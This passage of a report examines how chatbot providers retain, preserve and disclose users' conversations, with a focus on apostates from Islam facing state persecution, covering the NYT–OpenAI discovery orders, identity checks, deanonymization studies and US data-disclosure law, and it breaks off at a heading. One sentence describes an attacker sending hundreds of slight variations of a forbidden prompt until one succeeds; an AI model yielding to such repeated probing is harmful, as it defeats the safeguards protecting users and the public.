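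All six companies reserve the right to make exceptions to their stated retention periods for legal reasons, and most also do so for safety or security. Jennifer King and her colleagues at Stanford examined AI developers' privacy policies and criticised long retention periods and a general lack of transparency, according to Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot*. The terms can also be confusing. For example, one answer on xAI's page says that the company will not retain data after the session for people who use Grok without logging in, but another says that it may keep their content "on an anonymous basis".

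Temporary chat modes mostly protect users from someone who looks through their phone. An incognito chat with Claude never appears in the chat history or feeds the memory feature, but Anthropic keeps it for 30 days by default, according to Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*. ChatGPT's temporary chats may also remain on OpenAI's servers for up to 30 days. A temporary ChatGPT conversation can still use existing memories unless the user selects the unpersonalised option before starting, so an answer could mention something the user said months earlier. If the user later saves the conversation, it becomes an ordinary chat.

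Google's 72-hour retention period is much shorter, and it also applies to all new chats once a user turns off the "Keep Activity" setting. Google may still use those chats, with the help of human reviewers, to protect itself, its users and the public.

Some business customers can arrange for a provider to store nothing. Anthropic withdrew that option for its most capable models on 9 June 2026 and now keeps prompts and answers from those models for 30 days on every platform that offers them, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Its reason is that some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. Anthropic says none of its staff can read the stored conversations by default. It says only a small group of approved reviewers can open them, for example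 after an automated flag, and that it logs every access.

Nothing changed for Claude's consumer users, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. But a charity that wanted to build a private advice service for people leaving Islam could no longer use Anthropic's strongest models with zero retention.

### One conversation over 400 days

The table shows what Anthropic could still have, under its published rules, after a Claude user asks about leaving Islam on 1 September 2026 (day 0) and deletes the conversation the next day. It assumes no legal demand for the data and no feedback from the user. An incognito chat never enters the history, so the user closes it instead of deleting it.

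| Condition | Day 2 (3 September 2026) | Day 31 (2 October 2026) | Day 400 (6 October 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default retention, with training off and no flag | Gone from the history; back-end copy may remain | The 30-day limit expires and the back-end copy should be gone | Nothing should remain |
| Training allowed | Back-end copy may remain, perhaps with a de-identified training copy | A training copy may remain | A training copy may remain, until 2031 at the latest |
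| Chat flagged | Text and safety scores may remain | Text and safety scores may remain | Text may remain until September 2028 and scores until September 2033 |
| Incognito chat | Never in the history; back-end copy remains | Back-end copy should be gone | Nothing should remain |

An incognito chat is barely safer on the provider's servers than an ordinary chat that the user deletes promptly with training off. Its advantage is that it never appears in the chat history, which a brother or an officer might open. Flagged chats may be kept longer even in incognito mode. On its business products, Anthropic deletes incognito chats within 30 days unless it has flagged them as violations, and its consumer rule for flagged chats has no exception for incognito ones.

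The user can check the training setting, but may have no way of knowing that an automated system has flagged the chat. Someone who deleted everything on day 1 could therefore believe the text was gone when Anthropic still had it on day 400. The scores would reveal less than the text, but they could show that the chat had been flagged.

A temporary Gemini chat from day 0 would pass its 72-hour limit on day 3. If a reviewer had selected an ordinary saved Gemini chat before the user deleted it, that copy could remain until 2029. A user who pressed Claude's thumbs-up button in thanks for a comforting answer could leave a copy stored until 2031.

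### How a court suspended ChatGPT's deletion promise

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for using its articles to build ChatGPT. On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in the case, ordered OpenAI to keep data that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI had to set aside ChatGPT's output logs even when users had asked it to delete them or had a legal right to erasure, according to Maatman, Donoho and Ryan in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*.

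The order to preserve ChatGPT data in The New York Times's copyright case covered the free and paid consumer plans, the Team plan, and developers without a zero-retention agreement, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). It even covered temporary chats (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*). People who had used temporary chats because they feared discovery lost the 30-day limit on how long those chats were kept, because of a dispute that had nothing to do with them.

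The publishers wanted evidence of how ChatGPT used their work, and ordinary deletion was destroying some possible evidence. According to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), the Times hoped to find people using ChatGPT to get around its paywall. Such people might be more likely than others to delete their chats, so a sample of only the surviving chats could mislead the court. Judge Wang was concerned about this kind of bias and thought it was too early to decide whether the burden on OpenAI was proportionate. Within days, she refused to reconsider the order.

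OpenAI appealed, calling the demand sweeping and speculative and saying it conflicted with the company's promises to users. The two sides later negotiated a change, which the judge approved on 9 October 2025. The change ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve new data as of 26 September 2025, but the company still had to keep the logs it had already set aside and data from particular accounts the Times had identified.

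The change exempted conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom because of privacy law there. A convert who had fled to Berlin could therefore have her deleted chats erased, but the exemption didn't cover a convert in Riyadh.

OpenAI said in October 2025 that it still held limited user data from April to September of that year. Only a small, audited legal and security team could access it, and only to meet legal obligations. OpenAI said it would not give the data to the Times, the court or anyone else "at this time". A valid demand from another court or a government might also count as a legal obligation.

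Under this order, if a ChatGPT user outside Europe had asked about leaving Islam on 1 June 2025 and deleted the chat the next day, as in the earlier example, OpenAI would have had to keep it past the 30-day limit. The chat would probably still have existed on day 400, 6 July 2026, even if the user had chosen the temporary mode.

### The 20 million logs

The publishers wanted OpenAI to keep chat logs and also to hand them over, which is more intrusive than keeping them. According to OpenAI, they first sought 1.4 billion conversations. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) reports that they later asked for 120 million and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. The sample consisted of randomly chosen consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024, a period that ended months before the preservation order.

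In October 2025 OpenAI proposed instead to search the sample for the publishers' work and hand over only the matching conversations. The company argued that the other conversations had nothing to do with the lawsuit and that producing them would expose people who were not part of it. It had also offered general data on how people used ChatGPT.

The publishers argued that the unrelated chats were also relevant to OpenAI's main defence, fair use. This rule of US copyright law permits some copying without permission, and courts applying it consider whether the new use harms the market for the original. A broad sample of chats could show whether people use ChatGPT in place of a newspaper, even when its answers copy no article. Judge Wang accepted that argument in November 2025 and ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million logs. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026.

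Judge Stein acknowledged that users had sincere privacy interests, but found them adequately protected by the reduced sample size, OpenAI's removal of identifying details and a court order restricting use of the material. He distinguished ChatGPT users from people whose calls investigators had wiretapped, because the users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI.

That distinction offers little comfort to someone who turned to a chatbot because talking to anyone else was dangerous. Lee also doubts that de-identification fully solves the problem, since it depends on what each user has revealed. A user who has described their village, their father's position at the mosque and the date of a secret baptism may be identifiable even without a name. However, only the plaintiffs' outside lawyers and technical consultants were to see the logs, and they could not make the logs public.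 That disclosure carries far less risk for a convert than giving an unredacted chat to police in their own country.

In January 2026 the news organisations were also demanding that OpenAI retrieve and share potentially millions of deleted chats, according to a news report quoted in Instapundit's *PRIVACY*. Moreno (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* that the organisations asked for sanctions in July, accusing OpenAI of deleting logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search them.

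OpenAI called the accusations "blatantly false" and said The New York Times was trying to invade the privacy of people unconnected with the case (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI faces sanctions bid*, 2026). In August, OpenAI denied violating a preservation order and opposed sanctions that could stop it from relying on the 20 million chats itself (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026).

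The publishers have asked Judge Stein to decide the case without a trial. They were still waiting for a ruling in early November 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*), and it may not come until 2027 (The Standard, *NYT alleges Microsoft, OpenAI knew using news content was theft*). OpenAI gave no end date when it said it would keep the data from April to September 2025, so chats that users deleted in those months could remain on its servers for as long as the litigation lasts.

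## Can a conversation be tied to a named person?

A conversation can usually be tied to a named person, because a chatbot account is normally linked to a phone number, an email address or a payment record. In several states that punish apostasy, phone numbers are linked to fingerprints and national identity records. A careful user can remove some of these links, but what they write may still identify them.

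### From an account to a name

A chatbot provider can collect a lot of data besides the conversations themselves. Under an older version of its *Privacy Policy*, Anthropic received users' contact and payment details, the name of their mobile operator or internet provider, and their device's IP address, approximate location, time zone, and identifiers.

Many of these details identify someone only when another company matches them to a customer. An email address under an invented name often has a recovery phone number linked to it. A bank can identify a cardholder. When someone pays through Apple's or Google's app store, the chatbot company may never see the card, but the store has a record of it and of the account that downloaded the app.

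Identifying someone from an internet address takes more work. The chatbot provider's log shows the address and time of a login, and the internet company's records can show which customer had that address at that moment. Mobile networks often put many customers behind one address, so police may also need the connection's port number, which chatbot providers don't always log.

Device identifiers may allow a provider to link an account under an invented name to one under the user's real name. For example, a woman might use her own name on an account for work and an invented name on another where she discusses her doubts about Islam. If she opens both on the same phone, the provider may be able to see that they share a device, and could then identify her from the work account.

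Police can also start with a person they already suspect. They probably know the person's phone number and could ask the provider whether an account uses it.

### SIM cards and identity databases

About 160 governments require people to register prepaid SIM cards, according to *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIMs* by GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body. GSMA opposes these mandates and says there is no empirical evidence that they reduce crime. Saudi Arabia, Pakistan, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates are among the countries that also collect biometric data, according to TeleGeography's *Liberty vs Security*, which adds that Saudi authorities can see user records without a warrant.

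In Pakistan, anyone who buys or replaces a SIM gives fingerprints, which the seller checks against the national identity database, according to the Pakistan Telecommunication Authority's *Biometric Verification*. The system also logs every transaction so that officials can identify whoever is responsible for misuse, according to the regulator's *Telecom Industry Starts Issuing SIMs through Multi Finger Biometric Verification System*. An official with a phone number can therefore get a name. Applicants for identity cards must also state their religion, so the official may learn that the state considers the person who wrote about their doubts a Muslim. Investigators have already traced one Claude user through the national identity database.

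Avoiding SIM registration is also risky. In Pakistan, it is illegal to use a SIM registered to someone else, according to CW Pakistan's *PTA Declares Use Of SIMs Registered To Others Illegal In Pakistan* (2025). The regulator has also warned of legal consequences for using unauthorised foreign SIMs, according to Usama's *PTA warns against use of foreign SIMs* (2026). Police tracing a borrowed SIM would also reach its registered owner first. If a father has registered the whole family's phones, an officer would probably ask him who used the number.

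A state can also monitor the connection. Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025) describes a national firewall and an interception system that the country built with foreign technology. According to the newspaper Dawn's account of the same investigation, the authorities need only a phone number to start surveillance. Someone monitoring the network normally cannot read a chat, but traffic records could show when a subscriber used a chatbot.

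Data-protection law might limit how officials combine such records, but many countries have none. Privacy International's *SIM card registration* cites a GSMA figure that only 59 percent of countries with mandatory SIM registration have a privacy or data-protection framework. In countries without one, the group warns, the state can match SIM records with other databases to profile individual citizens.

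### Age and identity checks

Some providers now ask users for proof of age or identity. Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, announced age checks in October 2025 when it decided to bar minors from open-ended chats. In January 2026, OpenAI began using software to predict which ChatGPT users are under 18, according to its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). Anthropic started asking some Claude users for government ID and a live selfie in April 2026, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*.

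Anthropic's privacy policy has covered identity checks since 8 July 2026. The new clause, which ConductAtlas reproduces, allows the company to ask for verification "in certain circumstances". The data may include an image of the identity document, its number, the user's date of birth, a photo or video of their face, and facial geometry templates, which are measurements that software uses to compare faces. Anthropic says the change applies only to consumer accounts.

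Three help pages describe how the identity and age checks work: Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* and OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. Persona and Yoti are outside verification companies.

| Check | What triggers it | What the user shows | Who holds it, and for how long | What the provider gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, identity | Use of certain capabilities, routine integrity checks, or safety and compliance measures | Physical government ID, sometimes a live selfie | Persona; Anthropic's help page gives no period | Access to the records through Persona when needed |
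| Claude, age | Signs that the user is under 18 | A selfie, an ID document or Yoti's own app | Yoti, until it has checked the age | Pass or fail |
| ChatGPT, age | A prediction based on signals such as topics, hours of use and account age | A selfie, an ID document or both, depending on the country | Persona, for up to seven days | Date of birth or an age prediction |

Both companies have good reasons for these checks. OpenAI wants to shield minors from material such as graphic violence, sexual role play and depictions of self-harm. Anthropic says identity checks help it prevent abuse, enforce its rules and meet legal obligations. Such checks could, for example, make it harder for someone banned for writing malware to return with a new email address.

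For a person who depends on a false name, Claude's identity check is the most dangerous of the three because it connects a passport to an account and its conversations. Persona stores the images, but Anthropic decides how long to keep them. Anthropic promises not to share them except in response to valid legal process. The Yoti age check leaves much less data because a user can pass with a selfie alone, and Anthropic receives only the result.

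Doubting Islam is not a listed trigger for any of these checks, but ChatGPT's age prediction considers what users talk about and when. Someone hiding those doubts might chat after midnight, when the family is asleep, and write mostly about parents and school. The system has wrongly placed adults in the teen version, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*. They can normally keep using that version without showing ID, although OpenAI also issues some mandatory verification notices. Anthropic disables an account that appears to belong to a minor until its owner passes an age check.

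Tanya Chib, a technology lawyer quoted by PPC Land, objects that Anthropic's policy presents verification as a choice without saying what happens to people who decline. Others could not comply because Anthropic does not accept temporary paper IDs, and a convert who has fled abroad may have no other document.

### Why removing names may not hide the author

Deleting names from a chat log does little to hide who wrote it if the text still describes the people and places in the writer's life, as conversations about leaving a religion tend to do. A stranger might need days to identify a woman from her job, her town and her uncle's role at the mosque, but a cousin or a local policeman might recognise her immediately.

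Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, measured what a language model could infer after this kind of redaction. They studied complete ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also reported their age, gender and country. The model, Llama 3.3 70B, first removed messages in which users explicitly described themselves, for example by giving their age or religion. It then guessed each person's characteristics from the remaining messages.

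The researchers scored the guesses using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model puts people in the wrong group or leaves them out of the right one. The model scored 0.86 for country and 0.76 for gender, compared with 0.26 and 0.52 for always guessing the most common answer. When the model settled on the right country or gender, it typically needed only the first 5 percent of a person's messages.

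The model did worse with people who didn't fit its stereotypes. It correctly located only 53 percent of the Pakistani users, often because it treated fluent English or technical skill as a sign of living in the West. It also mistook 165 of the 360 women for men. A Pakistani engineer who writes polished English may therefore be harder to locate than someone who writes in Urdu, but can't rely on that for protection.

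Zaman and Garimella also had the model guess the religion of 212 of the Indian users, and it scored 0.71. About four in five Indians are Hindu, so if the participants had the same mix, answering "Hindu" every time would also have scored about 0.71. The model scored 0.83 when it used the participants' YouTube searches, partly because these included searches for prayers and scripture. Zaman and Garimella did not test whether a model can detect that someone is leaving a religion, but a user who asks a chatbot for help with leaving has usually said so outright.

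In the most extreme case in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model correctly inferred 15 of 21 personal characteristics from a single exchange.

Identifying a person by name from those characteristics is harder, but AI agents can sometimes do it. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave anonymised profiles of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, to an agent that could search the web. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, for $1 to $4 per profile. These people had publicly linked their accounts to LinkedIn, so they were easier to find than people who try to hide. The agent also named 9 of 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews with an AI, although the researchers had to judge those matches themselves.

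The one test on chatbot logs, in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), was small. An agent searched 30 ChatGPT conversations after the researchers had removed names, email addresses and file paths. It combined clues about location, research topic, publications and career dates, and correctly named one member of a group of at most 12 people.

Scientists and programmers leave many traces on the public web. A shopkeeper in Mauritania probably leaves fewer. This protects him from a stranger with a search engine, but much less from a government that can search school, marriage and SIM records. Matching a conversation to the wrong person is also dangerous, because police who trusted the match could arrest someone who had never used the chatbot.

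### What a pseudonym, no account and a VPN conceal

A virtual private network, or VPN, sends a user's traffic through another company's server. The local internet company then sees a connection to the VPN, and the chatbot provider sees the VPN's internet address instead of the user's. The VPN company can see both ends of the connection, though encryption should prevent it from reading the conversation.

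| Measure | Against the provider | Against the internet company or the state | Against someone holding the phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| False name on an account | Hides the name; phone number, payment, device and internet address may remain | Hides nothing | Hides nothing |
| No account | Avoids giving an email, phone number or payment details; internet address and device details remain | Hides nothing | Leaves no account history, but browser records may remain |
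| VPN | Hides the usual internet address; account details and text remain | Hides which service the user reached, but often not the use of a VPN | Hides nothing, and the VPN app may be visible |
| Anonymising proxy | Hides the account and internet address; text remains | May show a connection to the proxy | Depends on what the proxy's app stores |

These measures work better together, and one mistake can undo them. Someone who signs in once without the VPN gives the provider their usual internet address. A VPN does little for a person whose account is linked to their own phone number. Using a chatbot without an account avoids that problem. ChatGPT allows some use without an account, but Claude requires one.

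An anonymising proxy passes a user's messages to the provider without the user's account or internet address, but the provider still sees the text. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested whether a provider could recognise a former customer from that text. They took conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats with OpenAI's models, and compared the newest quarter with older ones from known users.

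The software correctly matched at least one anonymous conversation for up to about 10 percent of the known users, compared with at most 1 percent for random guessing. At the same setting, it wrongly matched 10 percent of the people who had no earlier conversations in the collection. It recognised 50 to 75 percent of programmers using coding tools, but that group had only about 30 people. Rewriting the messages to remove personal details and distinctive style made little difference. Someone who has already discussed their family under their real name is therefore taking a risk if they continue the same conversation through a proxy.

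Using a VPN can itself be an offence. Iran banned unlicensed VPNs in February 2024, but people there generally need a VPN to reach OpenAI's and Anthropic's chatbots, which the companies do not offer in the country. The United Arab Emirates punishes using a VPN to commit or conceal a crime, which could add a second charge to a blasphemy case. Pakistan's regulator has pressed users to register their VPNs, which would give the state a record of who has one. In November 2024, Pakistan's Council of Islamic Ideology, which advises the government on religious law, declared that using a VPN to reach immoral or illegal content is against sharia, though its chairman soon softened the statement.

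## Can a government that punishes apostasy obtain the logs from the provider?

A US provider should refuse a foreign prosecutor who openly asks for the chats of someone accused of apostasy. US law generally bars the provider from giving the text of stored conversations directly to a foreign government, and a US judge should not issue a warrant just because someone left a religion. The name and phone number behind an account have much weaker protection. A prosecutor who describes the case as terrorism or cybercrime has a better chance of getting both the chats and the account details. A government that controls the chatbot company may not need to ask anyone abroad.

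### What US law lets a provider hand over

The main obstacle is the US Stored Communications Act of 1986. Section 2702 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* (2018) forbids a provider from disclosing the contents of a customer's stored communications unless a listed exception applies. The exceptions include US warrants and orders from foreign governments that have a special agreement with the United States, but none covers an ordinary order from a court in Riyadh or Islamabad. Lawyers generally read the statute as barring US communications companies from giving stored content directly to foreign governments, according to the law firm ZwillGen's *Responding to Foreign Requests for Data Through the MLAT Process* (2017).

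The Act allows disclosure with the user's lawful consent. A detainee who signs a form after a night of questioning has not consented lawfully, but a provider in California cannot see how police got the signature. According to Google's *Requests for User Information FAQs*, Google requires legal process even when an agency asks on the user's behalf, and suggests that users who want to share their data download it themselves. Police can order a user in custody to download the data.

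The Act has different rules for non-content data, such as a user's name, phone number and login addresses. It bars providers from giving this data to a "governmental entity", but defines that term as an agency of the United States, a US state or a local authority. Another clause permits disclosure to anyone who is not a governmental entity. The Act therefore allows a US company to give the data to the Saudi interior ministry. ZwillGen reads the law the same way, but adds that companies generally insist on a treaty request unless there is an emergency.

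A provider that wanted to refuse could cite a 2018 amendment, but its argument would be weak because the amendment left the old definition unchanged. The amendment lets providers give customer records to foreign governments that have a special agreement. The provider could argue that Congress would hardly have needed to add that permission if every foreign government could already receive such records.

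This gap matters most when police already have the text. Suppose officers in Lahore find a screenshot in which someone rejects Muhammad's prophethood, and it shows the account's email address but no name. They need only the account's phone number from the provider, because they can look that number up in Pakistan's SIM records to find a name.

In *Suzlon Energy v. Microsoft* (2011), a federal appeals court ruled that the Act protects a foreign citizen's emails, at least when a US company stores them in the United States.

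### Whether the Act covers chatbots

Congress wrote the Act for two kinds of companies, those that carry messages between people and those that store or process data for customers. A chatbot provider arguably does both. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, argues that prompts and answers are clearly the contents of electronic communications. Pfefferkorn points out in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (2026) that US courts have treated exchanges between a person and a website this way for more than twenty years, even though only a computer is at the other end.

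Federal investigators seem to agree. An agent in Maine cited the Act when he applied for a warrant for a user's ChatGPT data, although Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have copied the wording from an older template. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* (2026) reports that lawyers on an expert panel thought many chatbots probably fall under the Act, but that a court could decide otherwise because the Act's definitions are outdated. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) found no reported decision directly addressing the question.

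The Act protects content held by a storage or processing company only if the company holds it solely to provide storage or processing and has no permission to access it for anything else. A chatbot user who lets the provider train on their chats has arguably given that permission. The part of the Act that covers message carriers might still protect them, but it applies to content in "electronic storage", and courts disagree about what that phrase includes.

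*Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (Pell and Salgado, 2026) proposes requiring US agencies to get a warrant for all content. It criticises the current law, which on some readings lets them get content without one if the user has already opened it or if it is more than 180 days old.

If a court held that the Act did not cover chatbots, a foreign government could ask for conversations as freely as it can now ask for account details, and only the provider's own policy could prevent disclosure. The US Constitution would be little help. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Chatrie v. United States* that police carry out a search when they obtain location data from a person's Google account. *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* (Suarez and Mieczkowski, 2026) predicts that the reasoning will help people resist demands for chat logs, because the Court rejected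 the idea that using a company's service gives up privacy in the data. But the constitutional rule restrains only US authorities, so it would not stop a Pakistani prosecutor from requesting logs or a US company from choosing to provide them.

### A direct order to the provider

The prosecutor's simplest option is to send the provider an order from a court in his own country. If the company has no staff or assets there, the order can't be enforced in practice, and the company decides whether to comply. Providers have accepted such orders before. In its 2010 guidance for police, Google said it might accept an order from a foreign judge for a user's registration details and recent login addresses.

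OpenAI has the most explicit rule of the three large US providers. Its policy on government requests, effective 1 January 2026, allows it to disclose data only under "valid legal process that is consistent with international human rights laws, principles, and norms", or in an emergency (OpenAI, 2026). The July 2024 version already included the human-rights condition (OpenAI, 2024). A foreign order must also be binding under the law of the country that issued it and consistent with US law and OpenAI's policies. Otherwise the foreign government has to go through US authorities.

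An order that named apostasy as the offence should fail this test. General Comment 22 already rules out penalties for apostasy, so OpenAI could refuse without developing its own theory of religious freedom.

The policy is less well designed to catch an apostasy case brought under another charge. An ordinary US or Irish request must include details such as the officer's contact information, the account, the type of data and the period, but not the alleged offence. The policy has no separate list of requirements for orders from other countries. A court order will often name the offence anyway, but if it mentions only "misuse of an information network", OpenAI's reviewer would have to ask for the facts before applying the human-rights test, and the policy does not require the reviewer to do so.

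| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders from outside the United States | Must be binding where issued and fit US law, human rights norms and company policy | Must be "valid legal process"; no separate foreign rule | Must fit US law, local law, international norms and company policy |
| Human-rights test | Yes, but the emergency exception is separate from it | None stated | Yes, through the Global Network Initiative's principles |
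| Emergency exception | Danger of death or serious physical injury | Possible imminent physical harm or death | Preventing death or serious physical harm |
| Notice to the user | Before disclosure, with exceptions | When someone requests the data, with exceptions | By email before disclosure, with exceptions |

Anthropic promises to check that each request is legally valid and says it may reject requests that are too broad or vague. An apostasy order from a Saudi court could be valid under Saudi law and narrowly worded, so the policy alone does not make clear why Anthropic would have to refuse it. If the Stored Communications Act applies, US law should still prevent Anthropic from disclosing the conversation. Anthropic would decide for itself whether to disclose the user's account details. It evidently expects some foreign requests, because in *Law Enforcement Requests* it asks officers which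 country their agency is in.

Google requires foreign requests to satisfy the principles of the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, human rights groups, academics and investors. Those principles commit members to respect privacy and freedom of expression when governments demand data. xAI tells its users less about how it handles requests. According to Pfefferkorn, its policy calls for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant" but does not clearly require a warrant for content.

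A prosecutor without a suspect might instead ask for everyone in a city who had asked a chatbot how to leave Islam. OpenAI's policy requires US and Irish requests to identify the accounts "unambiguously", which should exclude such a search, and OpenAI could hardly hold foreign police to a looser standard. But Pfefferkorn thinks such a search may be technically possible. In the Maine case, investigators gave OpenAI a particular prompt and answer to find one user's account, and OpenAI could probably use the same method to search for many users.

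Following a California law, Google already asks police from US states to attest that their requests do not concern certain abortion investigations. A provider could ask foreign police for a similar statement about apostasy and blasphemy, which could make it riskier for officials to disguise such cases as other charges. Some officers would lie, but others might hesitate to sign, and a proven lie would give the company a reason to reject that agency's later requests.

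### Mutual legal assistance

If the provider refuses a direct order, the prosecutor's government can ask the US government for mutual legal assistance. The request goes to the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs, which reviews it with federal prosecutors. A federal judge then decides whether the request is sufficient and can authorise a US order to the provider. The provider has far less room to refuse a US warrant or subpoena than the original foreign order.

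Of the nine states where apostasy can carry the death penalty, only Malaysia has a mutual legal assistance treaty with the United States. Pakistan has none. A court in a country without a treaty can still send a formal request, but US authorities have no treaty obligation to act on it.

Many treaties also require dual criminality, meaning that the conduct must be a crime in both countries. Treaties with the United States vary on this, but under section 3512 of the US federal criminal code, a judge may issue a search warrant for a foreign case only if the conduct would be punishable in the United States by more than a year in prison. Neither leaving Islam nor insulting Muhammad could meet that condition, because the First Amendment protects both.

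Dual criminality depends on what the suspect did, whatever the foreign law calls it, so it should block some requests that present apostasy as another crime. In 2014 Saudi Arabia's interior ministry classified calling for atheist thought and questioning the fundamentals of Islam as terrorism. If a Saudi terrorism request honestly described the user's conduct as writing an essay in defence of atheism, it would still fail in Washington. A request based on the Saudi cybercrime law's ban on online material that offends religious values should fail for the same reason.

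But the requesting government decides which facts to send. It could describe a converts' Telegram group as an extremist cell, or a gift from a foreign church as terrorist financing. US officials might recognise this tactic, especially in a request from Iran, but they may know little about the individual suspect. A judge can issue a warrant only if the evidence shows probable cause to believe a crime occurred. A subpoena for account details requires much less, and the rule in section 3512 applies only to search warrants. A government that disguises an apostasy case as another crime is therefore most likely to succeed when it seeks only the account owner's identity.

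A request made in good faith can also expose a user's religious doubts. Malaysian police investigating a real fraud might obtain a suspect's complete chat history and find months of questions about leaving Islam. Treaties often bar the requesting state from using evidence outside the case it was obtained for, but this restriction would be hard to enforce once that state's police had the files.

A US presidential review group estimated in 2013 that mutual legal assistance requests took about ten months on average. In the meantime, police can ask the provider to preserve the data. OpenAI keeps a copy for 90 days after a valid preservation request and for another 90 if the agency asks again. Its policy refers to government agencies generally, although the US law it cites, section 2703(f), gives only US agencies the power to make these requests.

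If a Claude or ChatGPT user deleted a conversation the day after police obtained a preservation order, the normal 30-day limit would no longer guarantee its erasure. If the treaty request took ten months, the 180-day preservation period might run out first, but when the warrant arrived, the provider would still have any chat the user had never deleted.

The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which opened for signature in October 2025, could give governments another way to obtain the logs. It lets states seek electronic evidence for any crime punishable by at least four years in prison, and apostasy and blasphemy carry longer sentences in several countries. A state may refuse a request if the conduct is not a crime under its own law, or if it has substantial grounds to believe that the purpose is to punish someone for their religion. The convention does not require refusal in either case, so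 a user's safety would depend on the country that received the request. *The Stored Communications Act at 40* (Pervaiz, 2026) examines how the Act's definitions of a provider shape this convention and other rules on cross-border access.

### Agreements under the CLOUD Act

The CLOUD Act of 2018 allows the United States to make agreements that let foreign police investigating serious crimes send orders for data directly to US companies. Under such an agreement, the Stored Communications Act no longer bars the provider from disclosing content. So far only the United Kingdom and Australia have agreements, and the US government has announced talks with Canada and the European Union, according to Microsoft's *Government Requests for Customer Data Report*. None of the four punishes apostasy. Microsoft received between 500 and 999 orders for content under the British agreement in the first half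 of 2025.

A state that executes people for leaving a religion should not qualify for an agreement, because the US Attorney General, with the Secretary of State's concurrence, must certify that the country protects privacy and civil liberties and respects human rights. Orders must concern serious crime and may not be used to infringe freedom of speech. The law also forbids a partner country from issuing an order on behalf of another government, so Saudi police could not ask the UK to get the chats for them.

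Whether a country meets these conditions is a political judgement by the US executive. If the executive ever certified a Gulf state, that state's police could send a terrorism order directly to a provider without persuading a US judge. The provider could still challenge the order, but it would be the first party outside the requesting country to review it and might have only the prosecutor's account of the case.

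### Emergency requests

Police can ask a provider for data without a court order if they say that someone is about to die. The Stored Communications Act permits emergency disclosures of content to a "governmental entity", which means a US agency, but does not expressly permit disclosures to foreign police. According to ZwillGen, US companies have disclosed data to foreign police anyway, relying partly on exceptions in their own terms of service.

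All three companies' policies allow emergency disclosure, and none restricts it to US agencies. OpenAI requires legal process to be consistent with human rights norms, but its emergency exception has a different test, a good-faith belief that the data is necessary to prevent death or serious injury. A careful reviewer would presumably consider what the police might do to the user, but the policy does not separately require this.

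A missing-person report fits this route better than an apostasy charge, which involves no danger to anyone's life except perhaps the suspect's. For example, a 19-year-old Saudi woman might tell ChatGPT that she no longer believes and then leave home. Her father reports her missing and tells police that she had talked of suicide, and the police ask for her latest login address so that they can find her. Everything in their request could be true, and a quick answer could still return her to the people she fled.

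Refusing can also lead to a death if the suicide risk is real. The provider might reduce the danger by contacting the user first or by sending details to a crisis service in the country where she is now. OpenAI asks police to describe the emergency, say why they have no time to get a legal order, and explain how the data would prevent the harm. From those answers, a reviewer might notice that the missing person is an adult who left voluntarily. A company can also contact police without being asked.

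### The promise to notify the user

Notice of a government request gives a user a chance to find a lawyer, warn friends or leave the country. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all promise to give notice, except in emergencies or when the law forbids it. OpenAI says that it tells the user before disclosing information, so it may not notify users of demands it rejects. Anthropic says it will notify users "if their data is requested", which on its face includes requests it refuses. A convert in Iran would want to know about a refused request most of all, because police who couldn't get the data from the provider might come to the convert's home next.

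OpenAI's exception for when notice is "prohibited by law" also leaves unclear which country's law counts. A Saudi secrecy order has no force against a company in San Francisco, but the company might still hesitate to ignore it if it had employees in Riyadh.

The notice can be dangerous. Google emails it to the user's account, and the subject line may appear on a locked phone where family members can see it. A relative with access to the account, such as a brother who set it up, would learn that a government had asked about the user, even if the email did not mention religion. If police had already taken the phone, they would learn from the email that the provider had received their request and would soon respond. They might then pressure the detained user for the data instead.

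Providers could let users choose in advance where to send a legal notice, such as to a lawyer or a friend abroad. None of the three policies mentions this option. A notice visible only after signing in to the chatbot would be less likely to be seen by someone glancing at the user's lock screen, but it wouldn't help a user who had deleted the app out of fear. Sending no notice would protect users whose inboxes are watched, but it would deprive others of a warning that could have let them escape.

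### What the transparency reports show

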